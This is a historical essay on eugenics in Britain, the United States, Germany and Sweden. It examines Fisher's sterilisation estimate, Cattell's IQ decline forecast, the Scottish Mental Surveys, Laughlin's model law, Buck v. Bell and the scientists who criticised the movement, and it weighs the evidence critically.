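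The most damaging objection came from people who ran institutions. Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist who chaired the Central Association for Mental Welfare's medical committee, said that only about one in twenty of the people certified as mentally deficient had parents who were also certified. Sterilising everyone certified could therefore reduce the next generation's cases by 5 per cent at most. The Eugenics Society proposed voluntary sterilisation, so the effect would be smaller still. Frank Gill, who ran an institution in Lancashire, said his impression was that very few of the parents of 2,500 inmates at one institution were certifiable, and that most were "decent self-supporting members of the community".

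In Fisher's model, 19 of every 100 affected people have at least one affected parent, and the number is higher if affected people tend to marry each other. Tredgold's estimate was about five. Most cases may have had other causes, affected people may already have had few children because so many lived in institutions, or doctors may have missed affected parents. Each of these explanations makes sterilisation less effective than Fisher calculated. Tredgold's figure is not precise either, since he relied on clinical experience and not a planned survey, but it was at least based on actual families.

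### How the Eugenics Society used the figure and then dropped it

The society reprinted thousands of copies of Fisher's article during the 1920s. Some people who quoted him overstated his result. In a 1929 address titled *The Duty of Medicine to the Race*, the president of a Bristol medical society credited Fisher with the view that preventing mentally deficient people from having children would probably reduce their number by a third in the first generation.

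By 1930 the society was campaigning for a law to permit voluntary sterilisation, which many doctors opposed. Its president, Sir Bernard Mallet, asked Fisher for a longer pamphlet. Mallet wanted "something technical and rather difficult to understand", with a mathematical formula or two, to show doctors that genetics was more complicated than they assumed. Fisher never wrote it. Mallet's request for mathematics that readers would struggle to follow is candid evidence of what the number was for.

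In July 1930 Fisher and other members of the society wrote to *The Lancet* that preventing all defectives from having children would reduce mental defect by as much as 17 per cent in one generation, "even on the most unfavourable genetic and social assumptions". This was untrue, because Fisher's own article included a less favourable case, starting with 30 affected people in 10,000, for which he calculated a reduction of 11 per cent. The letter also implied that 17 per cent was a cautious minimum, although the calculation assumed that every affected person would be found and sterilised.

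Mallet told Fisher that same month that the estimate was "one of the chief weapons at our disposal". The society's new pamphlet featured it prominently. In August *The Lancet* noted that other authorities expected no appreciable effect for a much longer time, and Tredgold called the figure an "absurdity". Carlos Blacker, the society's general secretary, had to negotiate with the medical organisations and found Fisher little help. Blacker complained to Julian Huxley that Fisher, it turned out, had only intended "an academic calculation" to correct the impression left by Punnett's article. Blacker still didn't know what figure Fisher would defend as achievable in practice. He asked Huxley to mention 17 per cent as little as possible.

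In October Fisher observed that most or all of the committee would have quoted his result as scientific opinion two months earlier, but now "would be afraid to mention it". He also thought that nobody had contested its validity. That was true of the algebra, but Tredgold had contested its application to real people, which was the only reason for putting it in a pamphlet. The second edition left the figure out. Mallet told Fisher about the omission and explained that, without the figure, the Central Association for Mental Welfare might well come to support the society's proposals.

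The campaigners therefore dropped the number mainly because it had become a nuisance, but they kept the same policy. If their case for sterilisation had rested on the 17 per cent figure, they would probably have reconsidered when they could no longer defend it. Instead, they brought a bill to Parliament the following year and lost.

Aylward and McGuire also trace how historians later reported the figure. In 1989 John Macnicol wrote that Fisher had estimated that 17 per cent of mental defectives owed their condition to heredity. Ten years later another history repeated this but attributed the estimate to Tredgold. In 2020 Richard Evans took 17 per cent to be the share of the British population whom Fisher considered defective. The figure was easy to misread because it gave the exact size of an effect but left everything else vague.

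### Cattell's forecast

Sterilisation of the feeble-minded concerned a small part of the population, and many eugenicists worried more about the average. Intelligence does not depend on one gene, so forecasting its average requires the calculation used earlier for height, which geneticists write as

R = h²S.

Here R (the response to selection) is the change in the average, h² is heritability, and S (the selection differential) is the gap between the average for parents and the average for all adults.

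In a hypothetical country, half the couples have three children each, and both spouses have an IQ of 90. The other half have two children each, and both spouses have an IQ of 110. The average adult has an IQ of 100. Counting each parent once per child gives an average of (3 × 90 + 2 × 110) / 5 = 98, so S is −2. If h² is 0.5, R is −1, and the next generation will average 99. If a generation lasts thirty years, average IQ falls by a third of a point per decade.

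Heritability (h²) is much harder to estimate than family size. Children resemble their parents partly because they grow up in their parents' homes, and Penrose warned that this makes the genetic part of the resemblance look bigger than it is. J. B. S. Haldane had said in 1924 that nobody could settle by reasoning alone how far heredity explained the mental differences between the children of different classes. Heritability also varies with circumstances. If every child has much the same food and schooling, genes will account for more of the remaining differences.

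Cattell had intelligence tests given to the children of one industrial city and one rural area, and published the results in 1937 in *The Fight for Our National Intelligence*. Across the whole range of scores, less intelligent children came, on average, from larger families. An article in The Spectator (1937) presented the findings to a general audience. Assuming that intelligence is largely inherited, the article concluded that the nation's average was falling by about one IQ point every ten years, and that the number of people on the borderline of feeble-mindedness was rising by about 25 per cent.

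One point per decade is a very fast decline. In the imaginary country above, with h² at 0.5, the couples with an IQ of 90 would need to have four times as many children as the others to cause that decline. Even if intelligence were entirely heritable, they would need to have nearly twice as many children as the others.

Cattell's method probably exaggerated the decline. He tested schoolchildren and asked about their brothers and sisters, which left out adults without children. If low-scoring adults were more often childless, the survey would have missed it. Growing up in a large, poor family might also lower a child's score for reasons unrelated to genes. The article cautioned that the result held for the whole country only if the two areas were typical, but it called both of its premises sound.

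It then predicted many social changes from the falling average. School standards would fall by about six months' worth of learning in one generation. Delinquency would keep rising, and so would unemployment, because too many people would be unable to learn skilled work. Serious novels and plays might give way to the escapist ones that "the aggressive and degenerating average" demanded.

The article then considered the objection that if children were going to lose half a year's learning, the government could make up for it by keeping them in school a year longer. It replied by asking whether "an artificially imposed appreciation of Shakespeare" is ever as permanent as one that comes from natural understanding. The forecast was then no longer only about what people would be able to do, because children who learned as much as their parents had, but needed more teaching to do it, would still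 count as evidence of decline.

To Cattell's credit, he checked his prediction in a 1950 paper subtitled "Test of a thirteen-year prediction". At the rate of decline he had predicted, average IQ should have fallen by a little over a point, but it had risen.

### The Scottish Mental Surveys

A much larger test came from Scotland. On 1 June 1932 the Scottish Council for Research in Education gave an intelligence test to almost every child in the country born in 1921, and on 4 June 1947 it gave the same test to almost every child born in 1936. *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence*, a later study using the data, gives totals of 87,498 children in 1932 and 70,805 in 1947. (The abstract of *The impact of childhood intelligence on later life* (2004) gives 89,498 for 1932, which makes no practical difference.) The Eugenics Society was among the organisations that urged the council to do the work.

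Godfrey Thomson, a professor of education at Edinburgh, devised the test and chaired the 1947 survey. He shared the society's fear. Deary (2013), in *An intelligent Scotland*, quotes a 1930 lecture in which Thomson called the higher birth rate of the "less capable" classes "the most important social problem we have with us today". But in another lecture that year, he said that everyone must have the best education they could enjoy, even if the highest intelligence was slowly bred out of the race as a result. Thomson, who had grown up poor, wanted to spend the same amount on every child's schooling. He accepted the eugenicists' forecast but did not think it outweighed what society owed to existing children.

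The survey was well designed for its purpose. The council tested nearly a whole age group both times, so an unrepresentative sample could not explain the result. The scores were comparable because both groups took the same test at the same age. If Cattell's rate had applied to Scotland, the average would have fallen by about one and a half IQ points in the fifteen years between the two groups.

The average score rose instead, from 34.5 to 36.7 out of a possible 76, according to Lothian Birth Cohorts' *The Scottish Mental Survey of 1947*, a history by the Edinburgh research group that later followed up many of the children. *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence* describes the rise as substantial, while the Lothian history calls it slight, which seems fairer for about two marks out of 76. For the forecast, the direction mattered more than the size. Researchers who largely expected a decline had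 looked for one across an entire country and found a small improvement.

The investigators did not discover why. They thought the children's environment had played some part, but researchers have never agreed on the cause. Researchers now generally regard the Scottish result as an early case of the Flynn effect, named after the psychologist James Flynn, who found that each generation tends to score higher than the last on the same intelligence test. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, shows how much living conditions could change. Between those born in 1940 and those born in 1980, scores rose, average height went from 175 to 180 centimetres, and the typical man's education went from 9 to 11 years. Average scores correlated almost perfectly with height (0.97) and education (0.99). These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two things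 that rise steadily for forty years will correlate. But better conditions can make a population five centimetres taller in forty years, which is too fast for genetic change to be a plausible cause.

### Could better conditions hide a genetic decline?

In response to these results, believers in the decline pointed out that R = h²S gives the change in the average only if conditions stay the same. When conditions improve, the observed change is the genetic change plus the environmental one. In Scotland, a genetic loss of one mark and an environmental gain of 3.2 marks would have produced the 2.2-mark rise that the council found. *By their words ye shall know them*, a 2015 paper, defends a version of this view. It argues that since the mid-nineteenth century natural selection has worked against general intelligence while better environments have raised measured performance, and it looks for evidence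 of both in the vocabulary people use.

The reply is logically sound, and the Scottish surveys can't refute it, but accepting it means giving up most of what the eugenicists had predicted. Cattell and his contemporaries expected scores to fall, not a hidden loss that better schools and food would more than make up for. The conclusions about schools, crime and work in the Spectator article also assumed that the population was actually becoming less able. If environmental gains can easily exceed genetic losses, governments also have a good alternative to controlling reproduction. Penrose made this argument in 1949, writing that a slight improvement in the environment during one generation "could easily swamp" any genetic effect of differences in fertility.

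For decades nobody could say whether there was a hidden genetic loss, because researchers could observe only test scores, schooling and family size. Now they can compare people's genes with the number of children they have. *The Bell Curve Revisited*, a 2016 study of American data, points out that people with less schooling can have more children without any genetic change, because a genetic decline requires people with fewer of the genes linked to schooling to have more children too. The difference in family size was itself sometimes tiny. Among Americans born in 1919, the study estimates 3.6 children for someone with ten years of schooling and 3.5 for someone with fifteen, though the gap widened for people born later.

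Several recent genetic studies do find a change in the direction that eugenicists feared. According to *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, published in 2022, this research shows that people with more of the genetic variants associated with longer education tend to have fewer children, but the effects appear to be small. As an explanation, the paper suggests that some people who can earn more have fewer children because they lose more income when they take time off to raise them.

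This gives some support to the idea of a hidden loss, and critics of eugenics should acknowledge that, but it falls well short of confirming Cattell's forecast. These variants predict how long people stay in education in the countries and periods studied, and that depends on many things besides intelligence. The pattern also varies by sex and place. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, a 2025 study, found that selection on education worked in opposite directions for men and women, and it lists similar findings from the Nordic countries. A trend that depends this much on how men and women divide work and childcare may not last for the many generations that a forecast of national decline requires.

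Some researchers still repeat the old warning. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, a 2023 study, quotes a recent review's claim that a continuing loss of cognitive ability could eventually bring "economic stagnation and decline, and civil instability". According to the review, the cause is social and economic progress, which raises the birth rate most among people of lower ability. But among Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, those who scored higher on the army's cognitive tests went on to have more children. If the review had described a general rule, Sweden should be a clear example of it because of its generous welfare state.

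## How did eugenic claims become law, and why did they fail in some countries?

In 1927 the US Supreme Court approved compulsory sterilisation by eight votes to one. Four years later the British House of Commons refused to consider a bill for voluntary sterilisation. Eugenicists in both countries relied on much the same science, including Henry Goddard's work on feeble-mindedness, so the science can't explain the different outcomes. The outcomes depended more on who drafted the laws and whether anyone with the power to stop them wanted to.

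### The Eugenics Record Office

In 1910 the biologist Charles Davenport, who ran two research stations at Cold Spring Harbor, near New York, persuaded Mary Harriman, a railroad magnate's widow, to fund a third institution there, the Eugenics Record Office. She gave more than $500,000 over eight years. According to the DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*, she then transferred the office, with an endowment, to the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a research foundation.

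The New York Times' *Harriman philanthropy to have a board of scientific directors* reported that John D. Rockefeller had also contributed. The inventor Alexander Graham Bell chaired the new board, which included professors from Harvard, Yale and Johns Hopkins. One of the office's aims was to find the best ways to restrict "the strains that produce the defective and delinquent classes". The directors therefore assumed that such strains existed, although the research should have tested this.

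Davenport hired Harry Laughlin to run the Eugenics Record Office. The Eugenics Archive's *Eugenics Record Office (ERO)* describes how the staff collected hundreds of thousands of family pedigrees, taught summer courses for caseworkers, and lobbied for sterilisation laws and limits on immigration, so the same people gathered the evidence and campaigned on it. By the 1930s Laughlin's misuse of data had become an embarrassment. The office closed in 1939, but the laws he had promoted lasted decades longer.

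### Laughlin's model law

Many American states had sterilisation laws by the early 1920s, but only California made much use of its law. In *Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"*, Wellerstein explains that Laughlin blamed bad drafting for this. State courts had struck down some of the laws, and officials found others too confusing to apply. In 1922 Laughlin published a model law for legislators to copy.

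It applied to the parents of "socially inadequate" people. Laughlin defined such a person as someone who persistently fails, compared with normal people, to be "a useful member of the organized social life of the state". He listed ten classes, including the feeble-minded, the insane, criminals, epileptics, the blind and the deaf. The last class, "dependent" people, included orphans, tramps and paupers. He put people in these classes regardless of what had caused their condition.

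Each state would appoint a State Eugenicist to investigate the whole population, with the power to make arrests. He could ask a court to order someone's sterilisation if, on average, at least a quarter of that person's possible children would probably be socially inadequate, or if at least half would carry the genes responsible, even without showing any sign of them.

The second test therefore covered healthy carriers of a recessive gene. On Punnett's figures, carriers for feeble-mindedness alone made up more than a tenth of Americans. Nobody could identify most of these people, and no state tried to sterilise that many. But the fractions made the law look like applied genetics, even though its central term depended on a judgment about who is useful. Wellerstein points out that Laughlin, who had epilepsy, qualified for sterilisation under his own law.

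### The Immigration Act of 1924

Laughlin also testified before the House Committee on Immigration and Naturalization in April 1920, at the committee's invitation. In the printed testimony, *Biological aspects of immigration*, he said that field studies had shown "there is such a thing as bad stock", and he cited Goddard's Kallikak family. He wanted officials to look into immigrants' family histories, and he replied "Exactly" when a congressman asked whether he meant an inspection like the existing one for livestock, plants and seeds.

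Laughlin supported his case with census data and a survey of foreign-born people in jails, prisons and reformatories. According to the Eugenics Archive's *Eugenics Laws Restricting Immigration*, he argued that immigrants, mainly from southern and eastern Europe, were polluting the American gene pool. A count of foreign-born prisoners can't show that, because immigrants were often poor, and many were young men, who commit more crime in most populations. The count might have been high even if heredity had nothing to do with it. But the committee's chairman, Albert Johnson, liked the argument and appointed Laughlin its "expert eugenics agent".

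Laughlin testified again in March 1924, and President Calvin Coolidge signed Johnson's bill that spring. The Act based each country's quota on the number of its natives living in the United States in 1890, before most immigrants from southern and eastern Europe had arrived.

Historians can document Laughlin's access to the committee, but it is much harder to show that he changed the law. Johnson already agreed with him. The Congressional Record for April 1924 lists petitions from Pennsylvania fraternal lodges supporting the restrictions, including one that asked specifically for the 1890 census. In his 1924 testimony, *Europe as an emigrant-exporting continent*, Laughlin recalled that Congress had excluded Chinese immigrants in 1882 and restricted contract labour in 1885, and he treated these as economic measures. Both laws long predated the Eugenics Record Office. Yuill's *America must remain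 American* stresses the part that liberals played in the Act's racial restrictions. Nationalism and fear for wages might well have produced a similar law without eugenics, though perhaps not one that members of Congress could defend on biological grounds.

### How Virginia got its sterilisation law

Lombardo (1985), in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles*, traces Virginia's sterilisation law to a few friends, using their private letters and the minutes of the institutions they ran. The popularity of eugenics mattered less to sterilisation in the state than one might expect. Albert Priddy, superintendent of the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, was sterilising women there by 1916 without clear legal authority, and later reports gave "pelvic disease" as the reason.

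Priddy had sterilised George Mallory's wife. In 1917 Mallory wrote to demand that Priddy release the couple's daughter, adding, "I am a humanbeen as well as you are." Priddy threatened to have him arrested. The Mallorys went to court, and their daughter was released. A jury found for Priddy in the suit over the operation, but the judge reportedly warned him to stop sterilising people until the law changed.

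Priddy and a colleague then put a sterilisation bill before a committee of the legislature, where it got one vote. The colleague remembered that the lawmakers laughed at them. A few years later, in 1923, the state was short of money, and the governor told the heads of the state hospitals to economise. They agreed to seek a law under which patients could be sterilised, leave and earn their own living. Priddy's friend Aubrey Strode, a lawyer and former state senator, drafted it using some of Laughlin's wording. It passed in March 1924 with two votes against.

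### Buck v. Bell

Courts in several other states had struck down sterilisation laws, so Strode advised the Colony to take a test case to the Supreme Court, if necessary, before sterilising anyone. The Colony's board chose Carrie Buck from the first eighteen patients Priddy proposed. Buck was eighteen, and her foster parents had had her committed when she was pregnant and unmarried. Her mother, Emma, was already in the Colony.

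At the trial in November 1924, Strode had to show that Buck was feeble-minded and likely to pass the condition on. Priddy put her mental age at nine and her mother's at nearly eight. To argue that the condition had reached a third generation, Strode relied largely on a social worker's remark that Buck's baby, Vivian, then seven months old, was "not quite normal". Seven of the eleven witnesses who appeared in court either had never met Buck or would not give an opinion of her mental condition. Laughlin sent a written statement from New York without examining her. Priddy had supplied his information by post, including a description of the Bucks as part of a "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class" of white Southerners.

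Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, called no witnesses, though he could have called her teachers. Lombardo found that she had reached the sixth grade in five years of school, and that a teacher had rated her "very good" in behaviour and lessons. Buck said many years later that she had become pregnant when her foster mother's nephew raped her. If so, her foster parents had a strong motive for sending her away. Whitehead never questioned them about it.

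Whitehead was a boyhood friend of Strode's and a former director of the Colony, where he had approved Priddy's requests to sterilise patients. The Colony paid his fees. In December 1925, after Whitehead lost in Virginia's highest court, he and Strode together told the Colony's board, which was supposed to be his opponent, that the case was "in admirable shape" to go to the Supreme Court. Lombardo concludes that Whitehead meant to lose, and the minutes of that meeting make a more innocent explanation unlikely.

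In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the procedure was fair, since Buck had received notice, a guardian, a hearing and two appeals. Virginia's legislature had declared that heredity plays an important part in mental defects, and the trial court had found that Buck would probably have socially inadequate children. Holmes said the justices couldn't rule, as a matter of law, that these grounds did not exist.

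If the grounds for sterilization existed, Holmes thought they were sufficient. He argued that since the state could ask its best citizens to die for the public good, it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who weakened it, to prevent "our being swamped with incompetence". He added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination also covered cutting the Fallopian tubes, and ended, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Even Priddy, who had sought Buck's sterilization, had classed her and her mother as morons, a milder grade than imbecile.

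The Court had used the eugenicists' forecast of decline to justify its constitutional ruling, though nobody in the case had made the forecast's supporters defend it. Holmes's comparison of sterilization with vaccination, which Laughlin had suggested in print, was also weak. A vaccinated person gets some protection from disease, and the penalty for refusing vaccination under the Massachusetts law Holmes cited was a five-dollar fine.

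Whitehead raised some of these objections, but only after the ruling had caused an outcry. In a petition for a rehearing, he wrote that competent doctors and sociologists all over the country denied the benefits of sterilisation, and that vaccination was nothing like permanent mutilation. The court refused the petition. John Bell, who had succeeded Priddy, sterilised Buck on 19 October 1927. Vivian made her school's honour roll and died of an infectious disease at eight.

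Lombardo believes that an honest lawyer might have saved Buck and perhaps overturned the law. It seems quite likely that one could have saved Buck, because the evidence about her was so poor. But the claim about the law is a guess, since Holmes deferred so heavily to the legislature that the court could easily have spared her and left the law in force for everyone else.

The hearings that Holmes praised gave later patients little protection. For at least ten years the Colony used the same guardian, Robert Shelton, at every sterilisation hearing. He sometimes represented up to twenty-five patients at once.

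Twenty states passed sterilisation laws in the decade after the ruling. Virginia sterilised more than 8,300 people under its law between 1927 and 1972. The Buck v. Bell Centennial Archive puts the national total at more than 60,000 operations in over thirty states, while Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* puts it at almost 70,000, about 20,000 of them in California. The ruling did not cause all of these, because California's programme was already running.

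### What Skinner v. Oklahoma changed

The Supreme Court considered sterilisation again in 1942. A 1935 Oklahoma law allowed the state to sterilise anyone convicted three times of felonies "involving moral turpitude". Jack Skinner had been convicted once of stealing chickens and twice of armed robbery. The jury in his sterilisation case had to decide only whether a vasectomy would damage his health.

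In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Skinner. William Douglas's opinion relied on the guarantee of equal treatment under the law. Oklahoma had exempted embezzlers, so a stranger who took more than $20 from a shop's till three times could be sterilised, while a clerk who pocketed the same money could not. The state did not argue that thieves passed on their criminal tendencies and embezzlers did not. Douglas called having children "one of the basic civil rights of man" and said that courts must strictly examine how any sterilisation law selects people.

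Chief Justice Harlan Stone agreed with the result but thought this reasoning missed the main problem, which was that Skinner had never had a chance to show that his criminal tendencies were not hereditary. Robert Jackson accepted both arguments and added that there are limits to the "biological experiments" a majority may conduct on a minority, but he left defining them to another case.

The ruling made it much harder to sterilise criminals, but it did not overturn *Buck v. Bell*. Douglas said he was not re-examining the states' general power to sterilise people, and that Virginia's law differed because sterilised patients could leave and make room for others. Stone wrote that a state could still sterilise people after a proper inquiry. Patients in mental institutions therefore gained little, and Virginia went on sterilising them for another thirty years. In 1981 a federal court declined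 to reconsider whether Virginia's old law had been constitutional, because the Supreme Court had upheld the practice.

### Britain: confinement but not sterilisation

British eugenicists did successfully lobby for one important law, the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, which let authorities indefinitely confine people classed as feeble-minded. Aylward and colleagues count this as a minor success for the movement, presumably because campaigners had also wanted sterilisation. But the Act had serious consequences for the people confined, and it also prevented most of them from having children. In 1929, an official committee estimated that 25,000 of the country's 300,000 "mental defectives" were in institutions.

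Archibald Church, a Labour MP, asked the Commons on 21 July 1931 for permission to introduce the Eugenics Society's bill on voluntary sterilisation. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, he said the operation would require consent from the patient, from a spouse, parent or guardian, and from the Board of Control, which supervised mental institutions. A judicial authority, such as a bench of magistrates, would also have to approve it. Church then undermined these safeguards by adding that he personally considered the bill "merely a first step" towards compulsory sterilisation of the unfit.

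By then the society had dropped Ronald Fisher's 17 per cent figure. Church told MPs that studies in various countries traced between 45 and 80 per cent of mental deficiency to heredity, and he urged them to "take the risk" of sterilising all defectives. Two years earlier, the Labour health minister had been more careful, telling an MP who asked about sterilisation abroad that the data "do not warrant any deductions" (Hansard, 1929).

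Hyacinth Morgan, a doctor and Labour MP, answered Church. He said that the apparent rise in mental deficiency came from better diagnosis and higher standards, and that the condition was fundamentally "an economic problem", caused by poor food, infection and bad midwifery. He called the bill anti-working-class and asked why nobody proposed to sterilise Europe's royal families, who carried haemophilia. He also doubted the promise of consent. He argued that a child of ten could not agree to lifelong sterilisation, and questioned whether relatives had any right to agree for someone the law considered unable to decide.

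Morgan was right to raise these doubts, but he wanted to segregate "defectives" rather than sterilise them, and he predicted that those who were sterilised would spread venereal disease and endanger women and children. Some of his biology was also nonsense, including his odds of one in five millions of billions.

The House refused permission by 167 votes to 89. Aylward and McGuire count 130 Labour members among the 167, but the party was not united. Church himself was Labour, and the division list shows that Ellen Wilkinson, a prominent left-winger, voted with him.

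Doctors had also weakened the bill before it reached Parliament. Alfred Tredgold and Frank Gill had drawn on their experience with patients and families to attack the society's predictions. The medical committee of the Central Association for Mental Welfare formally sided with Tredgold in September 1930, according to the association's *Sterilization of Mental Defectives*. Since surgeons generally assumed that sterilisation was illegal except to treat a disease, the society could not bypass its medical critics without a new law.

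The influence of Catholic opposition is harder to measure. Pope Pius XI had condemned eugenic sterilisation in December 1930, and Labour depended on many Catholic voters in industrial towns. Some of the bill's supporters blamed its defeat on MPs' fear of offending religious groups. That is plausible, but the division list doesn't record MPs' motives, and Morgan called the bill both anti-Christian and class legislation.

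### The appeal to choice

After the defeat, Carlos Blacker, the Eugenics Society's secretary, began to argue that legalising sterilisation would be fair to the poor, since rich people could already pay a private surgeon to do it discreetly. He also shifted attention from people with mental deficiencies to those with inherited physical conditions, whose consent was easier to defend.

His best example was a working man with deformed hands and feet, known to historians as Mr H. He had six children, the youngest with the same condition. Mr H had asked for help, and members of the society paid for his operation in February 1931. Blacker later drafted a letter for him to send to newspapers under a pseudonym, complaining that the poor couldn't get what the rich could. A magazine printed it in May 1932, and the society handed out copies at its meetings for years. Blacker had told Mr H that the 1931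 bill was "the thin end of a wedge" and would be followed by one that covered people like him.

The letter was propaganda, but Mr H did want the operation. Aylward and McGuire found 47 enquiries about sterilisation in the society's files from 1930 to 1936. Nine came from people who considered themselves disabled and did not want to pass on their condition, while others simply wanted reliable birth control. Because these people were few and had chosen to write to a eugenics society, we can't infer from their letters what most disabled people thought.

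In 1934 a British government committee recommended legalising voluntary sterilisation. In 1935 the journal *Mental Welfare* predicted that most Anglican and Free Church leaders would accept a law with safeguards for religious opinion, but no government introduced one.

### Germany and Sweden

In Germany, Prussian officials drafted a voluntary sterilisation law in 1932. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and gained the power to make laws without parliament in March. His cabinet adopted a compulsory sterilisation law on 14 July. It covered conditions such as "congenital feeble-mindedness", schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary blindness and severe alcoholism. Special courts of one judge and two doctors decided each case, and the police could take people to surgery by force. About a third of Germans were Catholic, but Catholic politicians could no longer block the law in parliament, and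 the government published it only after signing a treaty with the Vatican.

Wellerstein puts the number of people sterilised under the German law at many hundreds of thousands, and historians usually estimate about 400,000. Lombardo's figure of "millions", in a 1985 article, is far too high. Lombardo also says the law was based on Laughlin's model. The Nazis certainly valued Laughlin's work, as the University of Heidelberg gave him an honorary degree in 1936, but the Prussian draft shows that German eugenicists had plans of their own.

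Sweden's elected parliament adopted a similar policy. A 1934 law, passed while the Social Democrats were in government, allowed doctors to sterilise people without their consent if the doctors judged them mentally incapable of giving it. A second law widened the grounds for sterilisation in 1941, and Leonard gives a figure of more than 60,000 sterilisations from then until 1975.

The totals look different once population is taken into account. The rates below use each country's population in about 1940.

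| Country | Legal position | People sterilised | Per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | State laws, mostly compulsory | 60,000–70,000 | 5 |
| Germany | Compulsory, 1934–45 | About 400,000 | 60 |
| Sweden | Formal consent required from most people | More than 60,000 | 90 |
| Britain | No sterilisation law | No reliable total | – |

Sweden's rate does not mean its policy was worse than Germany's. Germany carried out its operations in about eleven years, while Sweden did so over more than thirty, during which its population grew. Many Swedish women, especially in later years, wanted the operation for medical reasons or to avoid having more children. Unlike Germany, Sweden did not go on to murder its psychiatric patients.

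### Why did the results differ?

The best-documented difference between Virginia and Britain is that the doctors who ran institutions led the campaign in Virginia, partly to relieve crowding and save money, while several of the most influential in Britain opposed it. These British doctors knew enough about patients' families to challenge Fisher's calculation. A shortage of money alone can't explain the difference, because Britain was in a slump in 1931 and Church also complained about the cost of institutions.

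Political representation probably mattered too. Labour MPs saw that officials would mostly apply the British bill to poor people, whereas nobody with power spoke for Carrie Buck. But Sweden's law passed under a Social Democratic government, so a strong workers' party was not always enough to prevent sterilisation laws. Such a party's response may have depended on whether it saw sterilisation as an attack on its voters or as part of a welfare state.

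American eugenicists could also try in forty-eight state legislatures and return after a defeat, as Priddy did, while the British campaign had to win in one Parliament. It is reasonable to infer from how the two systems work that this helped the Americans, though the inference can't be tested. Chance may also have played a part, since only 256 of the 615 MPs voted in 1931, and Church's remark about compulsion probably hurt his case.

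American courts did not reliably protect people from sterilisation. State judges had blocked several sterilisation laws before 1927, mostly because of unfair procedures or unequal treatment. Strode studied those decisions and wrote a law that provided a hearing, a guardian and a right of appeal. These protections failed Buck because people who wanted her sterilised controlled almost every step. British judges had no power to strike down an Act of Parliament, so if the bill had become law, the main protection would have been its requirement for consent.

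Sweden's experience suggests that requiring consent might have given people little protection. Officials there often made sterilisation a condition of leaving an institution, getting an abortion or being allowed to marry, and then recorded the operation as voluntary.

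## Was the main error bad science, bad values or misplaced trust in experts?

Scientists were criticising eugenics while legislators were passing these laws. Most critics attacked the movement's evidence or its snobbery. Few objected to the aim of breeding better people, and some of the most famous wanted to pursue that aim properly. Philosophers who have since tried to explain what was wrong with eugenics also disagree about whether the aim itself was wrong.

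### Bateson keeps his distance

William Bateson, the biologist who named genetics in 1905, founded the Genetical Society with Edith Rebecca Saunders in 1919. The Eugenics Education Society soon invited him to give its annual Galton Lecture. He began the lecture, in 1921, by explaining why he had never joined the society. In lines that Aylward and colleagues quote, he said that eugenists and geneticists would work best "without organic connexion". He compared alliances between pure and applied science to those of spiders, "in which the fertilising partner is apt to be absorbed".

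Bateson wanted to protect genetics, not the people eugenicists hoped to sterilise. He thought improving the human race was a noble aim, and he ended his 1909 textbook by predicting that less traditional societies would soon apply genetics to their own populations. In 1927, a year after he died, the eugenics society wrote to the Genetical Society's members asking for support. Four joined, including Saunders.

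Keeping quiet also did harm. In 1930 the potato geneticist Redcliffe Salaman complained in *The Times* that his colleagues had held "rather sternly aloof" from eugenics and that "retribution has overtaken us". He feared that eugenicists could now speak as though the whole profession agreed with them. Four years later a rabbit breeder, E. C. Richardson, proposed that the Genetical Society's committee should be free to comment on scientific claims about heredity in the press. A Nazi official had just defined a Jew as someone with more than 10 per cent "Jewish blood", and Richardson wanted geneticists to say that heredity does not work by percentages of blood. Salaman seconded the motion, but the members rejected it by ten votes to five. J. B. S. Haldane, the society's president, privately agreed with Richardson but thought that splitting the society would do more harm than a protest would do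 good.

### Hogben and Penrose attack the evidence

In 1931 Lancelot Hogben, a biologist at the London School of Economics, accused the organised movement of snobbery, racial prejudice, anti-Semitism and "ancestor worship", and of opposing feminism and better education. He also objected on scientific grounds that Fisher and others treated heredity and environment as separate causes, although the effect of a gene often depends on the environment.

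Suppose that one variety of wheat yields six tonnes per hectare on wet land and two on dry land, while another yields four tonnes on both. Nobody can say which is better without knowing where the farmer will plant it. Haldane made the same point about people. A change of environment may widen, narrow or reverse the difference between two genetic types. Anyone listing the best human stocks would therefore have to specify the conditions in which people would live.

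Lionel Penrose applied this reasoning to medicine. In a prize essay published in 1934, he pointed out that people may inherit a susceptibility to tuberculosis, but nobody develops the disease where the infection is absent. Eliminating the infection would be more humane and more effective than sterilising susceptible people. He later studied phenylketonuria, a recessive condition that can cause severe mental disability. Punnett and Fisher had assumed just this kind of condition in their calculations, but doctors later found that a special diet, started soon after birth, prevents most of the damage.

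Penrose questioned the movement's values more directly than most of its critics. He denied that any group of experts could decide which traits were desirable, because a trait that is a handicap in one environment may be useful in another. His argument doesn't apply to every trait, since some inherited diseases kill small children wherever they live. In 1949 he teased the Eugenics Society by pointing out that, under the biological meaning of fitness, "the superiority of the infertile intellectuals is illusory". By 1951 the society's leaders considered his pronouncements "just about our most serious problem".

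### Critics who kept the aim

Haldane wrote in the 1920s that many American deeds done in the name of eugenics had about as much justification in science as the Inquisition had in the gospels. He objected to the movement's class bias and poor evidence, but not to its aim.

Hermann Muller held a similar view. In a paper to the Third International Eugenics Congress in New York in 1932, he argued that economic inequality made eugenics impossible in the United States, because nobody could tell whether poor people had bad genes or had never had a chance. Three years later, in his book *Out of the Night*, he proposed that women could volunteer to be inseminated with the sperm of outstanding men. He thought that within a century or two most people might have the inborn quality of men such as Newton, Beethoven, Lenin and Marx. After the war, when he had turned against the Soviet Union, his examples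 no longer included Lenin or Marx, although there was no new evidence about their genes.

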